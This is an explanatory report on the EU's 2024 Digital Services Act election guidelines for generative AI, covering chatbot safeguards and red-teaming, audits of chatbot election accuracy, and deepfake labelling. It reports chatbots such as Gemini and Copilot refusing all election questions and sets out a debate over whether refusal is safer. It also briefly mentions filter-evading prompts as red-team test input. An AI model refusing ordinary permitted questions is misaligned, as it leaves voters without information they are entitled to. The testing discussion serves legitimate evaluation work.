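# The European Board for Digital Services and the EU's 2024 election guidelines on generative AI

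## What the guidelines are, and what part the Board played

The EU's 2024 election guidelines are recommendations from the European Commission, the EU's executive, on how the largest online platforms and search engines should keep their services from damaging elections. They are based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which sets out the duties of online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. The text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), has 78 paragraphs, seven of which deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The Commission published the guidelines on 26 March 2024, just over ten weeks before the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June, and formally adopted them on 26 April. National regulators contributed through the European Board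 for Digital Services, which had first met only five weeks before publication.

### The legal chain

Under Article 33 of the DSA, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" (a VLOP or VLOSE) once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the EU's population rises or falls by 5% or more, the Commission resets the threshold to a tenth of the population. The extra duties for these services begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of the designation.

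From then on the provider must look for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. Article 34 requires an assessment at least once a year, and also before the provider launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Adding a chatbot to a search engine shortly before a vote could well trigger this requirement. Every assessment must cover "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Article 34(1)(c)). The provider has to examine how its recommender system, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices affect the risk, and whether anyone is manipulating the service, for instance with automated accounts.

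Article 35(1) requires a provider that has found a risk to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, tailored to that risk and with particular attention to fundamental rights. It lists eleven kinds of measure that these "may include, where applicable", so the provider decides which to use. The last, point (k), is prominent marking of generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic. The law therefore included deepfake labelling as a possible measure well before the Commission wrote any election guidelines.

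Article 35(3) allows the Commission, in cooperation with the national regulators, to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 35(1) to a specific risk. The Commission must hold a public consultation while preparing them.

On its web page *DSA guidelines*, the European Commission describes such documents as non-binding. Following the recommendations is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance, though regulators can use them as a reference point when they assess a service. The press release of 26 March 2024 was stricter in its wording. Services that do not follow the guidelines "must prove to the Commission that the measures undertaken are equally effective", as quoted in *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (Lacourt, 2024). If the Commission receives information that casts doubt on those measures, it can request more information or open formal proceedings.

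That sentence has no counterpart in the guidelines. In them, the Commission writes of "supporting" providers and accepts, in paragraph 14, that the right measures depend on the service and on the risks it has found. The DSA's enforcement articles do not put the burden on the provider either. Under Articles 73 and 79, the Commission has to establish a breach, after sending the provider preliminary findings and giving it a chance to answer. The press release is probably best read as notice that the Commission means to use its powers to question services that depart from the guidelines, and that those services should have evidence ready.

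The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the DSA, but not for departing from the guidelines. Article 74 allows fines of up to 6% of a provider's total worldwide annual turnover if it intentionally or negligently infringes the regulation, disobeys interim measures or breaks a commitment that the Commission has made binding. The limit is 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's questions. Article 76 also allows the Commission to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to force a provider to obey a decision.

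The Commission cannot fine a provider just for ignoring the recommendation to try to make its chatbot misbehave on election questions before release. It can fine the provider if its measures, taken together, fail to meet Article 35(1), and the lack of testing might then be part of the evidence. The yearly independent audit under Article 37 has the same limit, because auditors check a provider against its duties under the DSA and its commitments under codes of conduct, and the guidelines are neither.

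### The Board and its powers

Article 61 of the DSA establishes the Board as "an independent advisory group" of Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities that coordinate supervision of the DSA in each member state. The Commission chairs the Board, convenes its meetings, prepares the agenda and supplies administrative and analytical support. The Board needs the Commission's consent to its rules of procedure. But it decides by simple majority, with one vote for each member state and none for the Commission.

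The coordinators come from quite different trades. Jaursch, in *More than an advisory group*, an analysis of the Board written around its first meeting, lists media regulators in Austria and Ireland, a competition authority in Denmark, a consumer protection authority in Latvia and telecoms regulators in Czechia and Romania. (Jaursch counts the Commission as a member too; Article 62 composes the Board of coordinators and gives the Commission only the chair.)

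The Board supports joint investigations, helps authorities to analyse audit reports, issues opinions and recommendations, and advises the Commission on enforcement against the largest services. The Commission can order special measures in a crisis only on the Board's recommendation. According to Jaursch, this safeguard was missing from the original draft of the law. When the Commission makes preliminary findings against a very large service, it must also take "utmost account" of the Board's views on them.

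Article 35(3) does not require a vote or a formal opinion for guidelines issued under it, and it mentions the coordinators but not the Board. The Board's link to such guidelines comes from Article 61(2)(b), which includes "coordinating and contributing to guidelines" among the Board's objectives.

The guidelines are easy to confuse with a yearly report for which the Board does have primary responsibility. Under Article 35(2), the Board publishes this report in cooperation with the Commission. It covers the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, broken down by member state where applicable, and best practices for reducing them. The second report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) is dated 1 July 2026.

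The election guidelines, by contrast, are the Commission's. Paragraph 8 describes the Board's part in one sentence, which says that the Commission cooperated with the coordinators through the Board's meetings when finalising the text. The Board's own *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators*, a later handbook for national regulators, also calls them "the Commission's Election Guidelines".

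### How the Commission drafted the text

The DSA began to apply to the first 19 designated services at the end of August 2023. The Commission then held ad hoc meetings, which it calls readiness dialogues, with several of the providers to gather information on what they already did during elections in member states. National authorities attended some of these meetings.

On 8 February 2024 the Commission opened a public consultation on a draft, which Miller's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on Proposed Digital Services Act Guidelines* (2024) described as the first draft guidelines under the DSA. The consultation closed on 7 March with 77 replies. The Commission's results page, *Digital Services Act* (2024), lists 34 civil society organisations, 18 very large services or business associations, 9 citizens, 8 academics and 5 public authorities, which leaves three replies unaccounted for.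 The Commission reported that respondents welcomed the initiative overall, though Verfassungsblog's *Risky Recommendations* (2024) called the draft too vague and too broad. The Commission also held round tables with civil society groups and providers.

The Board joined the process late, first meeting on 19 February, when the draft had been public for eleven days. According to a news report carried by Nordot, the Commission announced that the election guidelines would be among the Board's first tasks. The second meeting followed on 15 March, eight days after the consultation closed and eleven days before publication. The Board was also incomplete. Jaursch notes that some countries had not officially designated a coordinator immediately after the first meeting, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Services Act Roundup* (2024), Germany settled on its own only on 21 March.

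It is hard to establish what the coordinators changed. The Commission states on the results page that the final text takes account of feedback from the consultation, from round tables and from member state representatives, including the coordinators. Paragraph 75 of the guidelines lists the coordinators' input as one source among several. The Commission doesn't trace any addition or deletion to the Board in either place. Paragraph 8 supports only the claim that the regulators took part. A claim that the Board shaped a particular recommendation would need support from records such as the agendas, attendance lists and minutes for both meetings, which the Commission posts on its page *European Board for Digital Services*.

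Sources also disagree about when the Commission adopted the guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on mitigation of systemic risks* gives 26 March 2024, while Lewis Silkin's *European Commission publishes guidelines under the DSA* (2024) gives 26 April. On 26 March the Commission approved the content of a draft and published it. The covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of a draft Communication from the Commission* (2024), states that the Commission would formally adopt the guidelines once all language versions were ready, and that they would apply only from adoption. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2024) gives 26 April as the date of formal adoption, and the Official Journal published the text that day as C/2024/3014.

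The month between the March draft and its publication in the Official Journal seems to have been spent on translation rather than redrafting. The first 26 paragraphs of the draft, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2024), appear in the Official Journal with only punctuation changes, and paragraph 25 is still missing a verb. Because of the delay, the guidelines became applicable only 41 days before the first day of European voting, while the Commission recommends in paragraph 24 that election measures be running one to six months before an electoral period.

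### The contents, and the split in the AI part

After an introduction and a section on scope, the guidelines follow the course of an election. Paragraphs 18 to 25 cover a provider's internal organisation, including a dedicated team for each election that knows the country and its language. Paragraphs 26 to 35 set out general measures such as links to official voting information, fact-checking labels, limits on the amplification of disinformation, transparent political advertising and access to data for researchers. Paragraphs 36 to 42 deal with AI. The next sections cover cooperation with authorities and civil society (43 to 50), incident response during the campaign (51 to 58), a review afterwards (59 to 62) and specific advice for the June 2024 European elections (63 to 70). In the closing paragraphs, the Commission reserves the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. The guidelines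 apply to national and European elections, and also to regional and local elections and referendums where a provider's risk assessment finds a danger to them.

The Commission begins the part on AI by noting that people can use generative AI to make misleading material about politicians, events or polls, and that the systems can also mislead voters without anyone intending it, by fabricating information (hallucinations). In paragraph 37, it advises providers to address risks from both the creation and the dissemination of AI content, depending on the nature of their service, and to align their policies early with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was then still being adopted.

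Paragraph 39 concerns services that people can use to create deceptive, biased, false or misleading AI content. The Commission recommends that their providers "have" seven measures in place. These include techniques such as watermarks that make AI content detectable, warnings to users about errors, testing before release, and filters against prompts that break the provider's election rules. Paragraph 40 concerns services that people can use to spread such content. The Commission recommends only that their providers "consider" the measures it lists. These include rules to reduce the reach of AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process, clear labels on deepfakes, labelling options for advertisers, and moderation systems that can detect watermarks and similar signals.

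Neither verb creates a legal duty, and in both paragraphs the Commission ties the measures to the risks the provider has identified and limits them to what is technically feasible. Still, the wording changes what a provider would have to explain. A company whose chatbot lacks one of the seven measures has departed from a recommendation, while a platform that considered a labelling scheme and rejected it has, on a literal reading, done what the Commission recommended.

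The literal reading is weaker than it looks, though. Later in paragraph 40 the wording is firmer, and providers "should" adapt their moderation processes and algorithms to detect AI-generated material. The deepfake recommendation also closely follows Article 35(1)(k), so the legislator had already singled out that measure. Testing a chatbot on election questions has only a general basis in the regulation, in the points of Article 35(1) on testing algorithmic systems and reinforcing internal testing and documentation. The guidelines therefore use the firmer verb for some of the measures that the law describes less specifically.

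The Commission gives no reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is that the operator of a generative system has more control, since it can test and adjust the system before any voter uses it, while a platform that hosts other people's uploads has to judge their speech. This would fit with paragraph 41, under which providers dealing with harmful but legal AI content should give particular consideration to freedom of expression, including parody and satire, and need a fundamental rights assessment when they decide what to ban and remove.

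Paragraphs 39 and 40 apply by function rather than by company. A social network with a built-in image generator falls under paragraph 39 for the generator and paragraph 40 for the feed. If a user makes a fake video of a candidate with an outside tool and uploads it, only paragraph 40 applies to the network. The guidelines don't cover the toolmaker unless the Commission has designated its service. This leaves a gap, because a platform's software can read a watermark only if the toolmaker has added one in a form the software recognises. To address this, the Commission recommends in paragraph 40(d) that platforms cooperate with the providers of generative AI systems so that detection works reliably.

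## Testing and safeguards for AI systems that answer voters

Point (a) of paragraph 39 concerns watermarks and other machine-readable marks, while points (b) to (g) concern the answers an AI system gives. Most of these later points are meant to prevent mistakes rather than abuse. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline can cause someone to miss the chance to vote.

### What providers would have to do

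A language model generates text from statistical patterns in its training data, so it can state the last election's deadline as fluently as this year's. In point (b), the European Commission therefore recommends that providers make efforts to base election answers on reliable sources, such as information from the electoral authorities, and that quotations and references be accurate. A provider would have to connect its chatbot to official pages or data, have it consult them when a user asks a question, and check that the answer matches them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such connection for the US midterm elections. ChatGPT now draws on Democracy Works, which works with state and local officials to compile registration rules, deadlines and polling places, and monitors changes. A European version would need a comparable source for each of the 27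 member states.

Under point (g), providers should show voters the concrete sources behind a text answer where possible, or give them another way to verify it.

Some errors will still get through, so under point (c) providers should warn users that the system can be wrong and suggest that they consult authoritative sources. This is easy to do but probably the weakest of the six measures, since a warning does not correct a wrong election date. Point (c) also covers safeguards against creating false content with a strong potential to influence behaviour.

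Point (f) covers deliberate misuse. The Commission recommends filters such as prompt classifiers, programs that sort users' requests before the main system answers them. A classifier might block a request for a hundred invented eyewitness posts about ballot-stuffing. But the filter enforces the provider's own terms of service on elections, so it can only be as strict as those terms.

Under point (e), providers should choose performance metrics, including one for the factual accuracy of election answers, monitor them continually and act when something goes wrong. Errors can otherwise go unnoticed, for instance when a parliament changes the registration rules and the chatbot keeps giving the old ones. A sensible provider would track accuracy separately for each country and language. Paragraph 28 adds that metrics for election measures should be specific, measurable and time-bound, but the Commission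 doesn't set a target figure for chatbots.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Under point (d), providers should do this before they release a generative AI system, with a particular focus on elections, using both internal teams and external experts. They should document the exercise and then release the system in stages, for example to a small share of users first, so that an error the testers missed reaches fewer people before someone corrects it.

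Testers of a chatbot would need ordinary questions about registration, deadlines and candidates. They would also need hostile prompts, such as questions built on a false claim, requests for fake notices from an election office, and rewordings meant to get past a filter. Someone who knows the local rules then has to compare the answers with a checked reference in every language the service supports.

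Asking a chatbot a question once is not enough to test it, because its answers can change within days. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat 13 times, in German, who was standing in the 2023 state election in Hesse. The chatbot named two outdated candidates on 21 August and the right ones on 24 August, then was wrong again a week later. Only about a fifth of its answers were correct, but a tester who asked once, on 24 August, would have passed it.

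The Commission recommends red-teaming in two other places. In paragraph 27(d)(vi), it advises providers to consider adversarial tests of their recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what users see. External parties should take part and look for bias, vulnerability to manipulation and amplification of false information. They might test whether coordinated accounts can push a false story about closed polling stations into users' feeds. In paragraph 53, the Commission recommends including red-teaming in rehearsals of incident response, where the company tests its own staff and procedures, for instance by acting out the spread of a forged recording on the eve of a vote.

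The Commission leaves much of the testing under point (d) to the provider's discretion. It sets no pass mark and no minimum number of questions or languages. It doesn't define an external expert or require that the expert be independent of the company, and it doesn't say whether a provider should hold back a chatbot that does badly. Providers should document the tests, but the Commission doesn't ask them to publish the results. In paragraph 32 it only recommends being as transparent as possible about election measures in general. Point (d) also covers only the period before release, while companies keep replacing the models their chatbots run on. Unless each replacement counts as a new release, later versions are covered by the monitoring under point (e).

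A provider could run an easy test, file the report and still comply fully with the recommendation. Even then, the report would have some value because the Commission can demand internal documents when it investigates.

### A question about voting by post

Suppose a voter asks a search engine's chatbot when and how to vote by post. The answer gives the application deadline from the previous election and cites a "postal voting guide" that does not exist. It also links to the electoral authority's real page but states that voters can apply by email when, according to that page, they need a signed form.

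Point (b) should prevent the wrong date, because a chatbot that consulted the authority's current calendar would have had the right one. If the chatbot still gets the date wrong, testers should find the error before release under point (d), if their questions cover this country's postal vote. Monitoring under point (e) is the last chance to catch the error, and the only chance if the authorities set the date after release, as happens with snap elections.

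The invented guide also breaches point (b). This fault is the easiest to detect automatically because software can check whether a cited page exists. If the provider shows its sources, as point (g) recommends, voters can find the error too.

The misquoted page is harder to catch because the link works and the source is official, so a simple check would find nothing wrong. To meet the part of point (b) on not misrepresenting cited content, the provider has to compare the claim with the wording of the page. Point (g) helps only voters who open the link and read the page. The filters in point (f) would not catch any of the three faults, because the voter's question is harmless.

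Real chatbots have made mistakes much like these. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), which sums up the pro-democracy organisation's two years of election monitoring, includes a Copilot answer that explained how to vote by mail in France in the 2024 European elections, although France did not offer postal voting in them. The organisation's testers were also given broken, irrelevant and incorrect links. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found that Bing Chat often attributed false information to news outlets that had reported the facts correctly.

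### How often chatbots get elections wrong

The Bing Chat tests ran from 21 August to 2 October 2023 and covered elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics coded 1,374 answers and found that 31% contained a factual error, 39% evaded the question and 30% were accurate. The share of accurate answers was 52% in English, 28% in German and 19% in French. The researchers reported some of the errors to Microsoft, but a new sample a month later showed little change. These figures date from the first year of consumer chatbots and do not show how accurate chatbots are today, though the weaker performance outside English has lasted longer.

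Before the European elections of June 2024, Democracy Reporting International tested chatbots in ten languages on voting in ten member states. The chatbots did especially badly on registration and voting procedures. When asked in Turkish how to vote in the European elections, one gave instructions for Turkey's national elections. The organisation concluded that chatbots should decline such questions and send people to official sources. In its follow-up, Gemini and Copilot declined more often.

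In *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Weinmann and Allen repeated the exercise for the organisation a month before the German election of February 2025. They put 15 questions about the electoral process, including one on postal voting, to six chatbots in German and English. Gemini and Copilot declined all of them. The other four gave 30 answers each. Grok and the paid version of ChatGPT each gave two false or misleading answers, ChatGPT 4.0 gave six and Perplexity ten, a total of 20 out of 120, or one in six. The paper reports rates of 16% for German and 7% for English, but these fit the counts only if the refusals are included in the total. Without the refusals, the rates would be roughly 23% and 10%.

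The chatbots that answered generally linked to official information or encouraged users to consult it, and Weinmann and Allen credit them with following point (g), the recommendation on visible sources. Yet they all answered incorrectly when asked in German when voters would receive their polling notification.

Whether chatbots should refuse election questions is disputed. Weinmann and Allen argue that giving no information is better than giving false information, because the user will look elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics accepted evasion where a question called for an opinion, but thought that a chatbot unable to name the candidates was of little use. The Commission does not recommend either refusing or answering outright, though points (b) and (g) make sense only for a system that answers. When Democracy Reporting International checked newer versions of Gemini and Copilot in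 October 2025, they no longer declined election questions.

The largest recent audit comes from the United States. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, covers 2,400 answers collected from six models in June 2026, in English and Spanish, across ten states. For each state, fifteen questions were the kind that voters ask, and five contained a false or misleading claim. Before collecting the answers, the researchers wrote full reference answers from official sources.

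In English, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. About 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were basically correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accurate and complete share in English, at 89%, while Meta's Muse Spark had 61% and twice gave the wrong election date. The models handled false claims much better, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time.

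De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with changing rules or a history of disputes, asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces that may lack the safeguards of the public apps. The percentages are therefore rough and don't apply directly to Europe. The gap between English and Spanish is still a bad sign for the EU, where most voters will ask in a language other than English.

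Error rates differ widely in other American tests. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT's rate of verifiable factual errors on routine voter questions fell from 8.2% to zero between autumn 2025 and winter 2026, while Google AI's fell from 6.9% to zero. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers contained at least one factual error. States United and Forum AI tested different systems with different questions, so both results can be right.

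In the States United study, ChatGPT gave incomplete candidate lists for nearly 90% of queries about governors' races, though it made no factual errors. A provider that measured only factual errors under point (e) could therefore report a perfect result even if its answers often left out candidates.

Before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, tested how ChatGPT and Gemini advise people on whom to vote for. It used five sets of beliefs, each matching one party's positions. The researchers described the resulting guidance as confident in tone but unstable. Official sources can't solve this problem, because no electoral authority publishes a correct answer to whom someone should vote for.

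### The Commission's questions to Bing and other services

The Commission began asking about chatbots before it had finished the guidelines. On 14 March 2024 it sent requests for information on generative AI to Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. According to Out-Law News, the services had until 5 April to answer the election questions and until 26 April to answer the rest. On 8 May the Commission sent X a further request that covered, among other subjects, its risk assessment for generative AI tools (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024).

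Bing's reply did not satisfy the Commission, which on 17 May sent Microsoft a legally binding request for internal documents and data that Bing had not disclosed. The Commission suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA over hallucinations, the viral spread of deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) announced the request and noted that the election guidelines, then three weeks old, had identified generative AI as a risk. Microsoft had until 27 May, ten days before voting began, and faced fines if it missed the deadline. In a dpa report carried by Nordot, a spokeswoman said that the company had fully cooperated with the earlier, voluntary request.

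The European Commission's enforcement list, updated on 24 July 2026, shows no formal proceedings or fine against Bing, and the Commission has neither established a breach nor publicly cleared the company. The list shows one more request to Bing, on 23 September 2025, but it was unlikely to concern election chatbots, because the App Store, Booking.com and Google Search received requests the same day. The list also includes an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, opened on 26 January 2026, but does not name elections as a ground.

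### Which chatbots the guidelines reach

The guidelines apply only to designated services, so whether they cover a chatbot depends on where people use it. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. On that view, the guidelines cover Copilot inside Bing, the AI answers in Google Search and Grok inside X.

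ChatGPT is the first chatbot to be designated in its own right (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to users' questions. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so in early December 2026 ChatGPT does not yet have to assess and reduce its risks to elections under Articles 34 and 35.

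It is unclear how much of ChatGPT those duties will cover. The designation rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission has not yet decided. If it rejects that reading, the rules could cover a question about postal voting only when ChatGPT searches the web before answering.

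The stand-alone versions of Gemini, Copilot and Grok appear to remain outside the guidelines' direct scope, as do Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity. None of them is on the Commission's list of July 2026 or among the three services it added in August. For these services, the guidelines are at most a "source of inspiration" under paragraph 17.

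## Labelling deepfakes and working with fact-checkers

A fake recording of a candidate can reach a large part of the electorate, whereas a chatbot that gives a wrong deadline misleads the person who asked. Most people who hear the recording never use the system that made it, so the Commission recommends measures for images, audio and video both in the tools that generate them and in the feeds of the platforms where they appear.

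### From the generator to the feed

Under paragraph 39(a) of the guidelines, providers of generative systems should make their output detectable as AI-generated, using robust techniques that other companies' software can read. The European Commission considers this particularly important for content about candidates, politicians and parties. It lists several techniques and lets providers choose among them.

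A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. The generator alters the pixels of a picture or the sound wave of a recording by amounts too small for people to notice, and a detector built for that pattern searches for it. Metadata is information attached to the file, such as the tool used and the date. Anyone can edit it, so some companies add a cryptographic signature, a code computed from the file and its metadata with a secret key. If someone changes either, the signature no longer matches. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's SynthID watermark and its support for C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata about a file's origin.

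The Commission also mentions fingerprints and logs. A fingerprint is a compact description of a known file that a platform can compare with new uploads. It helps platforms detect copies of a fake that someone has already identified, even if the original never carried a mark. A log is a toolmaker's record of what its system produced, which the toolmaker can check a suspicious file against.

When a user uploads a file, the platform's software should look for these signals (paragraph 40(d)). If the content is a deepfake, the platform should consider labelling it clearly or marking it prominently in another way (paragraph 40(b)). The Commission also recommends giving users simple tools to label their own AI content, which matter most when the software finds no signals.

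The Commission recommends that the label stay on the content when other users share it on the same platform, but makes no such recommendation for copies that move to another service. A voter who saves a labelled video and sends it through a messaging app will normally pass it on without the label, unless the label is part of the image itself.

Point (c), which covers advertising, is stricter than point (b). Platforms should offer advertisers a label and require it in their advertising policy whenever an advertisement includes AI-generated content, even if the content deceives no one. A party that illustrates a paid post about pensions with an obviously artificial AI-generated drawing would have to label it. Point (b) would not cover the same drawing in an unpaid post, because the drawing is not a deepfake.

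Finally, the Commission advises platforms in paragraph 27(d)(iii) to consider limiting how far their recommender systems amplify deceptive, false or misleading AI content about elections. The post stays online, but the platform stops recommending it to people who don't follow the account. Paragraph 40(a) has a similar aim but covers only false AI content about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities. A fake video of a candidate drunk at a party would fall under paragraph 27(d)(iii) but probably not paragraph 40(a).

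### Where the chain breaks

Metadata is the easiest mark to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many services delete it when they compress an upload. Any signature stored in the metadata is lost too. Watermarks are more durable, but heavy compression, cropping or re-recording can weaken them until software can't reliably detect them.

Some AI-generated content has no watermark, because anyone with a suitable computer can run an openly available model and switch off the part of the program that adds one. Platforms then have to rely on classifiers, programs that use the content alone to estimate the probability that a machine made it. Classifiers tend to do worse on generators not covered in their training. Audio is especially difficult because a short, noisy clip gives software and listeners little to examine. Democracy Reporting International already considered synthetic text and audio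 hard to identify in 2022, and expects that people will be unable to recognise most deepfakes by eye or ear as quality improves. It adds that deepfake disinformation has not yet appeared on a systematic scale.

A recording without a label may still be fake, and voters who are used to seeing labels on AI content may take it for real. Voters may also doubt genuine recordings, which helps dishonest politicians dismiss them as AI, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

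Marks can also lead platforms to label too much. The Commission suggests that providers may mark authentic footage that someone has altered with AI. If a platform turns every mark into a "made with AI" label, a real photograph of a rally will get one even if the photographer only used AI to remove a lamp post. To avoid this, the platform needs to know what the AI tool changed.

The Commission leaves the design of labels to the platforms, but asks them to consider graphics, position and timing, to draw on research, and to test labels before release. Besides checking whether users notice the label, a useful test would show a false AI video to two groups, one with the label and one without, and compare how many people believe it and want to share it. It would then repeat this with a true video made with AI. If the label lowers belief equally in both videos, it has made people more suspicious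 without helping them tell true from false.

The Commission also does not say what share of AI content a platform should catch. Paragraph 61 lists figures for a platform's report after an election, including response times and the reach of the content it acted on, but not the proportion of AI content it labelled. Outsiders could measure this by uploading marked images from several generators and counting how many get labelled. In paragraph 42, the Commission encourages platforms to build tools that let researchers find and study AI content, which would make such audits easier to run on real posts.

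### Origin and truth

A "Made with AI" label identifies where content came from, while a fact-check assesses whether a claim is true, and the two often differ. An artificial voice can read out the correct opening hours of a polling station. A genuine video of a riot in another country can circulate as footage of this morning's vote, and no watermark detector will flag it. A platform that labelled every deepfake correctly would still miss this kind of falsehood, which costs nothing to make.

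In paragraph 27(c)(i), the Commission gives fact-checking labels as an example of how platforms can add context to posts. Independent fact-checkers, or the fact-checking teams of independent media organisations, supply the verdicts. Fact-checking should cover the whole EU and its languages, with closer cooperation with local fact-checkers during elections, and the labels should use plain language. Local knowledge is needed because a fact-checker who doesn't know how a country counts postal votes will struggle to check a rumour about them.

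Under paragraph 27(d)(ii), platforms should also consider making posts less prominent once fact-checkers have found them false. The fact-check then has some effect even on users who never read the label.

In paragraph 40(a)(ii), the Commission also recommends that platforms tell fact-checkers about the deceptive AI content they find, to reduce the risk that it spreads on other services. This partly makes up for labels that disappear when a file moves between platforms. If one company finds a watermark in a clip and tells fact-checkers, the fact-checkers can publish a warning that also helps people who see a re-recorded copy elsewhere.

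In paragraph 50, the Commission recommends that platforms work with independent fact-checking organisations that have high standards of methodology, ethics and transparency. It gives membership of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which has a published code of standards, as an example of how to show this. It also says the collaboration should be transparent, and notes that some signatories of the Code on Disinformation list the organisations they have agreements with.

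These recommendations commit platforms to rather little. The Commission recommends collaboration without mentioning payment, although checking a recording takes skilled people and time. It also presents fact-checking labels as one of several ways to add context, so a company that replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users could argue that it still gives readers context. That would be harder to reconcile with paragraph 50, which separately recommends working with independent fact-checking organisations, but that too is only a recommendation. Platforms' willingness to do such work has changed with politics. Democracy Reporting International links Donald Trump's re-election in 2024 to major platforms' retreat from efforts to ensure that content is authentic.

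### A recording two days before the vote

Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts a clip in which a candidate seems to tell an aide that she has paid a mayor to buy votes. The candidate denies that the conversation took place. Something similar happened in Slovakia, where fabricated "leaked" recordings suggested that a liberal candidate was plotting to buy votes.

In the hypothetical case, the forger used a voice-cloning service that adds a watermark and signed metadata. He then played the audio through a loudspeaker, recorded it on a phone and posted the recording under a still photograph. This removed the metadata, and the platform's software finds only a faint trace of the watermark, too weak to justify an automatic label.

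A moderator who knows the country now has to look at the clip, and the platform should alert fact-checkers. The fact-checkers may already have found it and reported it through the rapid response system, the Code on Disinformation's channel for election alerts. They can compare the clip with real recordings of the candidate, find out where she was on the date it was supposedly recorded, and ask the voice-cloning company to search its logs. These checks could take an hour or the whole weekend.

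Meanwhile the platform has to act on incomplete evidence. If it removes the clip and the recording turns out to be real, it has hidden a serious allegation from voters just before an election. If it does nothing, its recommender system may show a forgery to a million people before anyone has checked it. Temporarily limiting recommendations of the clip, with a notice that fact-checkers are examining it, seems most defensible because the platform can easily reverse the limit. The notice should not say "made with AI" until someone has confirmed it.

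On Saturday afternoon the fact-checkers conclude that the recording is fake. The platform can now add both labels, one for the clip's origin and one for the fact-checkers' verdict. It can also reduce the clip's reach further, or remove it if the platform's rules forbid such fakes. It can fingerprint the clip to find other copies. But many people who heard the clip on Friday will never see the correction, and in some countries campaign silence laws restrict what the candidate may say on the last day.

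Automatic fingerprint matching would also flag news reports about the forgery and users' posts debunking it, because they contain the same audio. A comedian might also use the candidate's cloned voice to make an absurd campaign promise. Paragraph 41's safeguard for parody, satire and political expression should protect the sketch, because hardly anyone would take the promise as real.

A "satire" caption can't settle the matter, however. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors often left deepfakes of their opponents unlabelled and shared them under the plausible guise of satire, which created a risk that voters would believe them. A moderator has to consider how an ordinary viewer would understand the clip in a feed, without the context of the account that posted it. The company should have settled most of these questions long before that Friday, in the fundamental rights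 assessment of its removal rules.

### Artificial images from official party accounts

Political parties, as well as anonymous forgers, are part of the problem. In the German federal election of February 2025, about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts by the major accounts of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) contained AI-generated content, more than for any other German party. Democracy Reporting International's review of elections from 2023 to 2025 takes this figure from WhoTargetsMe, a group that tracks online campaigning.

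The posts rarely carried a label. Some contrasted smiling blond families under an AfD government with glowering dark-skinned men. The organisation also found that far-right parties in six countries used AI to promote themselves in the 2024 European elections, despite a commitment in a code of conduct not to use unlabelled AI content.

The 7% is a share of posts, so it doesn't show how many people saw them. It also includes pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs, so not all the missing labels are failures under paragraph 40(b). Realistic images, by contrast, can deceive voters. In Poland's 2025 presidential election, supporters of Karol Nawrocki, who won, shared AI images of cheerful citizens holding signs with his name, without disclosing that these people did not exist. A label would have told voters what they needed to know, because the deception was in presenting invented supporters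 as real.

### What the AI Act makes compulsory

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes part of this advice law. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. It does not impose duties on platforms simply because they host other people's content.

| Measure | 2024 guidelines | Article 50 |
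|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Recommended for designated services that generate content | Compulsory for providers of generative systems, with exceptions such as standard editing |
| Detection at upload | Recommended for platforms | No duty for platforms |
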